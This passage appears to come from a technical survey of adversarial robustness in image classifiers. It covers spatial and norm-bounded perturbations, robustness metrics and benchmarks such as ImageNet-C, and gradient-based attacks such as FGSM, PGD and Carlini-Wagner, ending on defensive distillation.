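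Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested changes of this kind, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations on each image, from 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The last column of the table gives the share of images that a network labelled correctly under all 775. Two of the networks were adversarially trained on images perturbed within an L∞ limit.

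| Network | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against L∞ changes gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it made the worst case much worse.

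Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, which may remove information the network needs. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, which kept everything in the frame, and trained new networks on these images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%. Anyone would notice a 30-degree tilt, but people would still recognise the object. These changes are small in a different sense from the L∞ changes, because people can see them but they don't change the right answer.

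An attacker needs very little skill to find rotations and shifts that cause errors. Without using the network's weights, an attacker who took the worst of ten random attempts reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. The usual gradient-based search was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 62.7%. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle and position vary, and a search that only climbs uphill often stops on a low one.

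Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that even a one-pixel shift significantly changed the network's internal representation for about 40% of test images, including in leading models, a change that does not always alter the label. With their remedy, a one-pixel shift could fool the networks on fewer than 5% of images, but accuracy fell by about 1%. For the larger rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random versions of each image and combined the network's predictions on several transformed copies by vote. This raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 but only to 56% on ImageNet.

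### Distances closer to human vision

Some researchers have looked for a better distance measure instead of adding rotations and shifts as a separate case. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. By this measure, moving the white bar by one pixel is a small change.

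Training against L∞ changes also gave surprisingly good protection against Wasserstein changes. An attack with a Wasserstein limit of 0.1 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. A network trained to be provably robust to L∞ changes of 2/255 was less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered photographs, at 66%, but its accuracy fell only to 61% under the same attack.

The result was very different when the limit applied to wave patterns instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these patterns, from broad to fine, and an attacker can change each one slightly. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis, tested this attack on leading CIFAR-10 defences from the RobustBench leaderboard. At a limit of 20/255, where the change still looks small to a person, every network's accuracy was close to 0%.

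Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding an ideal distance for deciding which changes count as small is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could correctly label a new photograph by copying the label of the nearest photograph in a labelled collection that includes every class, which would give them a perfect classifier.

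This definition of alignment is strict, since every photograph of a cat has to be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. A useful perturbation set only has to separate slight variants of one photograph from images that show something else. The proof does not rule out distances that do this better than L∞ or L2, but it makes it unlikely that researchers will find a perfect distance before they have a perfect classifier.

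### Withstanding several kinds of change

Because no single distance measure is good enough, researchers can test a network against several perturbation sets at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let an attacker choose, for each image, whichever kind of change works. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 classified 71.0% of images correctly when the attacker could use only L∞ changes. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also choose L1 changes, and to 8.7% when the second option was rotations and shifts. A network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0% against L∞ changes.

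A simple mathematical task helps explain why robustness to one kind of change can work against robustness to another. In one version, each input has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue usually equals the label. Each weak clue is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is 0.02 if the label is +1 and −0.02 if the label is −1. Added together, the weak clues give the right label about 98% of the time.

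An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak clue from an average of 0.02 to −0.02, so that together they indicate the opposite class, while hardly changing the strong clue. An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but using the whole limit on the weak clues would change their total, which averages 200, by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong clue to withstand the L∞ attack and on the weak clues to withstand the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks. They proved a similar but slightly weaker result for L∞ changes and rotations, where the rotation hides the strong clue by moving it among the weak ones.

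Photographs are more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks on two kinds of change at once, accuracy against an attacker who could choose either was 61.1% for L∞ and L1, and 65.7% for L∞ and rotations. A network that lost nothing by combining the first pair would have scored 66.2%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, far less than the task would suggest.

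A network that withstands two kinds of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. Such mixtures reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes had a smaller effect, reducing the 61.1% to 58.0%.

On MNIST the L∞ limit is typically 0.3, much larger than for photographs, but networks can withstand it by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Most pixels in these digits are already close to one of those values, and an attacker can only raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, so rounding undoes the change. Tramèr and Boneh found that their L∞-trained network had learned something similar, with a first layer that ignores values below a threshold. Such thresholding gives no protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely.

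### When the right answer changes and the network's does not

A network can also fail by keeping the same answer when the answer should change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples, in which someone changes what an image shows but the network does not respond. The paper set no limit on the size of the change, and found that one could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without affecting the network's activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) limited the changes to the ε-ball and found that networks trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to these examples than ordinary networks.

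Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem on MNIST. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly stable network still classifies the image as a 3. To produce such images automatically, they took a test digit and searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing slight shifts and rotations. They then copied as few of the differing pixels as they could, or moved every pixel towards the other digit as far as an L∞ limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

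Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when it copied pixels, typically changing about 25 of the 784. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 21 of 100 digits, and with a limit of 0.4, on 37. Alterations made by hand with the 0.4 limit succeeded on 88% of digits.

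These images exposed a weakness in a network with certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a stated size alters its answer on a given input. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed the original answer even for images that had become different digits. The certificates covered 87% of the MNIST test digits at an L∞ limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

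Undefended networks did better on this test than defended ones. Among the successful alterations at an L∞ limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while one trained against L∞ changes of that size never did. Those percentages come from only 21 images, but the pattern was the same for the 55 digits with copied pixels, where the undefended network agreed with the people 80% of the time and every defended network did worse. Networks trained at higher limits also did worse than those trained at lower ones.

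A ball that is too large makes this kind of failure unavoidable. In the earlier example, the nearest number to 0.2 with a different label is just below 0, about 0.2 away, so a classifier that gives one answer everywhere within 0.4 of 0.2 must be wrong about some of those numbers. The same is true of an image whose ε-ball reaches into another class. Shrinking the ball removes this conflict, but the network may then be too sensitive to harmless changes outside it, such as a small rotation.

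The usual score can even be higher for the worse classifier. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1 and labelled by their sign, and a classifier scores a point for an input only if it gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius ε around it. With ε = 0.4, the perfect classifier scores 60%, because it gets no points for numbers within 0.4 of the boundary, and a classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50%. With ε = 0.6, the perfect classifier scores 40% and the constant one still scores 50%. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for some data, a radius only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

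A network can learn to be this stable and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may contain nothing like their altered images, in which case a network loses no accuracy by getting them wrong. The tidying also creates misleading clues. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that an MNIST digit is an 8, but it would be a poor one in handwriting generally. Small changes to each pixel hardly affect this number, so a stable network can still rely on it. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

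Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. The evidence for photographs is weaker. Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand L∞ changes of 32/255, which is four times the usual limit and can be enough to turn an image of one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues think these networks may already be too stable but did not test them.

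Chowdhury and Urner suggest giving each input its own radius instead of using the same ε for all of them. The radius is a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, the balls around examples with different labels never overlap, but they can still cross the true boundary. For example, if the true boundary is at 0, the training examples are at −0.2 and 0.3, and the fraction is one half, each ball has a radius of 0.25. The ball around −0.2 then extends past the boundary to 0.05. More training examples near the boundary would reduce this error. For photographs, the method would still need a distance that reflects what people see.

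## From single inputs to a robustness score

For a given norm, each test image x has a distance d(x) to the nearest image that the network labels as something other than x's correct label. Most experiments use this criterion for error. If the network already mislabels x, d(x) is 0. A test set of 10,000 photographs therefore has 10,000 distances, which researchers must reduce to one number or one curve to score the network. Different ways of reducing them can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

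### Robust accuracy and mean distance

Robust risk at a limit ε is the share of test inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake:

robust risk(ε) = share of test inputs with f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε, or 1 minus the robust risk. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. The mean minimal distance is the average of d(x) over the test set, so it does not depend on ε.

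Suppose two networks classify the same five photographs, and the L∞ distances are measured in steps of 1/255. The distances are 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6 for network A, and 0, 1, 2, 9 and 13 for network B. The first distance is 0 for both because both networks misclassify the unaltered photograph.

| Score | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 40% |
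| Robust risk at 4/255 | 40% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 40% |
| Robust risk at 8/255 | 100% | 60% |
| Mean minimal distance | 4/255 | 5/255 |

Network A is more robust at 4/255 and network B at 8/255. B has the higher mean distance, but only because of the fifth photograph. If B's distance on that photograph were 7 instead of 13, its mean would drop to 3.8, below A's. The median distance is 5 for A and 2 for B, so a researcher who reported medians would rank A higher.

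Some papers report an attack success rate instead. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes it only over the inputs the network classifies correctly before the attack. Network A gets four photographs right, and an attacker limited to 4/255 can make it misclassify one of them, so the success rate is 25%. A poor classifier can therefore have a low attack success rate, because the photographs it already got wrong do not count.

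For a large network, attacks give only upper bounds on these distances. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The same is true of mean distances.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy at every ε, so there is no need to choose one. Network A's curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at 3/255 and 40% at 5/255, and reaches zero at 6/255. Network B's curve falls faster at first but does not reach zero until 13/255. The area under each curve equals the network's mean minimal distance, which for A is (0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1)/255 = 4/255.

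*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this way of comparing classifiers, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the curves of real classifiers cross. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks, four of which were trained with different robust training methods. The adversarially trained network had the highest robust accuracy of the four at 1/255 (62%) but the lowest at 8/255 (8%). A network trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss went from third at 1/255 (57%) to first at 8/255 (27%).

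Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 did not check for this, because they gave results for only one limit. Testing at a single limit also encourages overfitting. A training method can raise the score by pushing a network's mistakes just beyond the ε that everyone tests, without making the network much more stable. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found curves that bent at about the limit used in training, which they thought could be a sign of such overfitting. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained at limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and again found that robustness at one limit did not carry over to another.

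Larger networks also change rank as the limit on the input change varies. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L∞. Yet they found only one pair whose L∞ curves crossed above the usual limit, which suggests that most of the L∞ changes in rank happened below it. The standard leaderboard may therefore be a fair guide to rankings at somewhat larger L∞ limits.

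### How steeply the output changes

A local Lipschitz constant measures slope instead of distance. Let g(x) be the network's margin, meaning its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The network makes a mistake when the margin falls below zero. Around an input x, the constant is

L = the largest value of |g(x′) − g(x″)| / ‖x′ − x″‖ for any two different inputs x′ and x″ in a chosen ball around x

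If the margin at x is 2 and L is 10 within a radius of 0.5, the margin cannot reach zero before a distance of 2/10 = 0.2. An attack gives an upper bound on d(x), while a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound, so researchers use these constants in proofs. The constant alone is a poor robustness score because multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten also multiplies L by ten without changing any label. Bounding the distance requires the ratio of the margin to L. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also note that the Lipschitz approach can restrict what a network can represent and can require a lot of computation.

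### The worst case and the average case

All the scores above assume an opponent who finds the most harmful perturbation. If the perturbations come from a faulty sensor, it makes more sense to ask how often they cause a mistake:

probability of error = average over test inputs of Pr[f(x + η) ≠ y]

Here η is random noise from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network's answer is correct, or unchanged, under this noise. If one in a million perturbations of a photograph causes a mistake, the photograph counts as a complete failure in the worst-case score but as 99.9999% of a success in the average-case score.

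Wang and colleagues argue that the worst-case score can mislead when there is no attacker. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical images. It withstands every allowed perturbation on 80% of the images, but often misdiagnoses the other 20% when random noise is added. If noise causes an error half the time on that 20%, the network misdiagnoses 10% of noisy images overall. A second network that withstands 95% of random perturbations misdiagnoses only 5%, even if an attacker could fool it on far more images. The second network is better for a hospital with noisy scanners and no attackers.

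The average also takes much less computation to measure. Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy of each test image is often enough, because the errors in the estimates cancel out over a large test set. The worst case requires a separate search for every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a formula for the worst case in which the attacker picks one δ and applies it to every image. In most experiments the attacker picks a new δ for each image, which does at least as much damage.

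### ImageNet-C

An average-case score depends on which kinds of damage go into the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set, so that researchers could not pick the kinds that suited their method. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes three types of noise, four types of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Researchers are not supposed to train on the damaged images, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage it was not trained on.

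Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet:

corruption error for fog = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 had a far lower error rate on undamaged photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error rate before dividing. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 80% on average, and a newer network's from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error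 is 36/36, or 100%, because fog raises both error rates by 36 percentage points. They found negligible improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets on this relative measure.

The benchmark also measured the effect of JPEG compression, which its designers had not intended. They distributed the images as compressed JPEG files, which added faint compression marks to every kind of damage. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network trained on noisy images. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves and 10% accurate on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

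ImageNet-C was the standard test of its kind for years, but it no longer reliably measures how networks handle unfamiliar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that newer networks train on huge collections of pictures from the web, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, so a high score may show only that a network has seen such distortions before. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. The accuracy of the networks they tested varied far more on these images than on ImageNet-C. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best of them. This is not a general comparison with human vision, because the people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and the designers had chosen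 distortions that would be hard for people as well as networks.

### From synthetic damage to new photographs

Adversarial perturbations and ImageNet-C both alter existing photographs, but a network in use receives new ones, which may differ from its training data in lighting, background or the type of object. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to check whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to these natural differences. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which was collected to reproduce the original test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and sets of neighbouring video frames.

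More accurate networks usually do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues first worked out how well a network should do given its ordinary accuracy. They fitted a line to the results of 78 networks with no special robustness training, and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary test set

For ordinary networks, a line fitted to their accuracies on the original test set and ImageNetV2 predicted the second from the first almost perfectly. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicts 68% and the network scores 70%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points. Most methods that protected networks against artificial changes left them close to the line on natural changes, and scores on artificial changes were at best weak predictors of effective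 robustness to natural ones.

Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. On two sets of video frames, where neighbouring frames look nearly the same, they scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, so the ones based on ResNet-50 still scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 on these frames.

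Larger and more varied training data was the only thing that helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small and unreliable. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness. Of two networks trained with a Google collection of 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) showed that carefully chosen sets of synthetic corruptions predicted natural robustness better than existing benchmarks did. The weak link that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness was therefore partly due to the choice of corruptions. Networks trained on web-scale data, such as CLIP, later did much better on the older natural test sets, but Li and colleagues doubt that this proves they generalise better. Some of those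 test sets overlap in style with the web collections, so the networks may have done better because they were trained on similar images.

### Why rare random errors imply very near adversarial ones

Ford and colleagues showed that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes are closely linked if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image. The link holds even though networks often withstand random noise much larger than the adversarial change that makes them fail.

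Start with an image x of n numbers that the network classifies correctly, and suppose that all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary at L2 distance d. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, since movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference. In any single direction, this noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however large n is. A noisy copy is therefore an error if that one component exceeds d, which has probability

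μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is far longer because it changes every number in the image. Its typical length is σ√n, or about 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an adversarial example about 170 times closer to the original photograph than a typical noisy copy is. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the photograph would move each number by about 0.15 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

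Making the random errors rarer helps little. If only one noisy copy in a million causes an error, the nearest error is still only 0.48 away. A researcher who tried a thousand noisy copies would probably see no errors and might conclude that the network was safe. The formula also fits the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused few extra errors in small MNIST networks. The average adversarial distance for one of those networks was about sixteen standard deviations, and noise would essentially never reach a flat boundary that far away.

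Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each photograph, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted.

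Part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that if a share μ < ½ of noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But this guarantee covers only the noisy copies, and the original photograph could be much further from any error. Suppose the boundary were a sphere of radius 5.7 centred on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.5 in such an image and would cross the sphere about 1% of the time. The formula would then give a distance of 0.23, but the nearest error to the original would be 5.7 away.

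The assumption fails for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which ignores pixel values below a threshold. It withstands small L∞ changes much better than an ordinary network, but in noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. A boundary can also bend the other way. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from a panda photograph, based on the noisy copies that an ImageNet network labelled as a miniature poodle. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so the actual boundary probably curves away from the photograph.

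The formula does not cover corruptions such as fog, which change many pixels in a coordinated way. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on a CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark from 76.3% to 80.9%, mostly through gains on noise and some types of blur. But it lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change. Ford and colleagues expected adversarial and corruption robustness to improve together, and for noise they largely did.

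### Measures proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to replace the standard score, robust accuracy at one ε, and two of them use probabilities. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares the worst-case definition with the probability that a random perturbation leaves the network's answer unchanged. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a similar probability as the training objective, instead of the loss on the single worst perturbation. These measures suit random damage but are less reassuring against an attacker, because the calculation with flat boundaries shows that an error can be close to the input even when a random perturbation is very unlikely to cause it.

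Levene and Harris propose replacing a single measurement of error under noise with a bound. They call a network θ-robust if its average error stays at or below θ in at least 95% of random draws of noise, and they report the smallest such θ. Computing θ only requires running the network many times, without access to its weights, and the method also works for networks that predict a quantity instead of a label. They then plot θ against the strength of the noise and fit an S-shaped growth curve, which shows how much noise a network can tolerate before its error starts to rise quickly. The evidence so far is modest, since two of their five datasets have 31 entries each and the largest test used 1,000 MNIST digits.

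Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, objects to reducing robustness to any single number. Margins, robust accuracies and certificates each record one aspect of a network's weakness, but none shows how the vulnerable share of the data grows as the limit on input changes rises. Huang's theory assigns every data point the smallest change that leads to a failure, much like d(x), and studies the set of points that fail within each limit. It also separates whether a nearby failure exists from whether an attacker can reach it. The theory is a mathematical framework and does not yet provide a score that a laboratory could compute.

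Scionis and colleagues challenge existing leaderboards most directly with their Defense Optimality Index. For each test image, they take the largest distance that any network in a fixed group achieves. A network's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the curve for these best distances. If the group consists of networks A and B, the best distances for the five photographs are 0, 3, 5, 9 and 13, which average 6. The index is 4/6, or 67%, for A and 5/6, or 83%, for B.

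The new index is therefore a rescaled mean distance. It removes the choice of ε, but it also gives weight to very large distances, including those where the change might alter what a person sees. Ranking by the index instead of by robust accuracy changes the order of the top networks. At the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of 67.8% and a third has 66.5%, but the third has the highest index, 87.7% compared with about 84% for the other two. The third network ranks only 13th, 14th and 16th out of 20 when the distances use the L0, L1 and L2 norms respectively, so the ranking still depends heavily on the norm.

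Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on which networks are in the group, and that an average doesn't show whether a network is strong against small changes or large ones. They used only attacks that follow the network's gradient, so a network with a defence that makes the gradient useless could receive a high index even though its nearest errors are as close as before.

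## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Finding a network's exact robust accuracy requires determining, for every test image, whether the network misclassifies any allowed copy. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can move by up to eight steps either way, which gives 17 choices per value and about 10^3,780 copies of a single photograph. There are better methods than trying every copy, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

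Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network and counting the images it still labels correctly. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and an attack fools it on 3,000 of those. The estimated robust accuracy is 60%. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 6,000 images. A better attack might fool the network on another 500, which would lower the estimate to 55%. Further attacks cannot raise the estimate, because an image counts as a failure after one mistake. The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low. A certificate errs in the other direction, because it counts only images on which it rules out every mistake.

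Most of these tests are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and the details of any defence.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014 as a quick alternative to the slow search of the 2013 experiments. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

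x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so only the direction of each entry matters.

Suppose a linear model with two features computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂. It predicts "positive" if s is above 0, and it gives "positive" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). The input is (0.6, 0.3), its true label is "positive", and ε is 0.1. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.85, 1.28). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1.

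| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Probability of "positive" | 57% | 45% |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Answer | positive | negative |

The step lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. No other change within the limit could lower it further, because both features have moved as far as allowed in the harmful direction. The method is therefore exact for a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

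For a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only close to x. The loss may rise at first in the chosen direction and then fall before the step reaches the edge of the ball, or a different corner of the ball may have a much higher loss. A network can also learn to withstand only this attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images made by the fast gradient sign method with large perturbation limits, the networks learned to recognise those images but had no resistance to an attack with several steps.

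### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

next x = project(current x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at current x))

If a step takes the image outside the ball, the projection brings it back. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping each value. For example, if a colour value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the limit is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step would raise it by 2, the projection sets it to 108 instead of 109. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball and may repeat the search from several starting points, because they can lead to different peaks of the loss.

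The table shows how the measured accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 throughout.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy, with the images transferred | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

The network was the same in every row. A researcher who tested it with only the fast gradient sign method would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

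Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images to see whether a longer search would raise the loss much further. The searches ended at many different places in the ball, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks but proved badly wrong for many other defences.

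### Searching for the nearest mistake

PGD fixes the limit and looks for a mistake inside it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the network is from giving the wrong label. Before a network computes probabilities, it computes a score for every label, called a logit. If the attacker wants "deer" and the logits are 4.0 for "horse" and 3.1 for "deer", f is the difference, 0.9. Once "deer" has the highest logit, f is 0 and only the distance term remains, so the search pulls the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the two labels.

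Here the constant c multiplies the label term, whereas in the 2013 method it multiplies the distance, so a large c favours a successful attack over a small change. The attack uses binary search over 20 values of c to find the smallest that works. It writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps the values within the valid range of 0 to 1. Clipping them to that range instead can leave the search stuck.

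Carlini and Wagner chose this design by comparing seven versions of f. The best version found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original input than the worst did. They also adapted the attack to other norms. The L0 attack starts by allowing changes to every pixel, then repeatedly excludes the pixel that contributes least until it can no longer succeed. The L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds.

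The attacks succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried. On their CIFAR-10 network, the L2 version needed an average distance of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack. On an ImageNet network, they could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

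### Gradient masking and the broken defences

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks partly to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a network while dividing its logits by a constant, typically 100, before turning them into probabilities. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce those probabilities, with its logits divided by the same constant. After training, the second network runs without the division, so its logits are about 100 times larger than normal.

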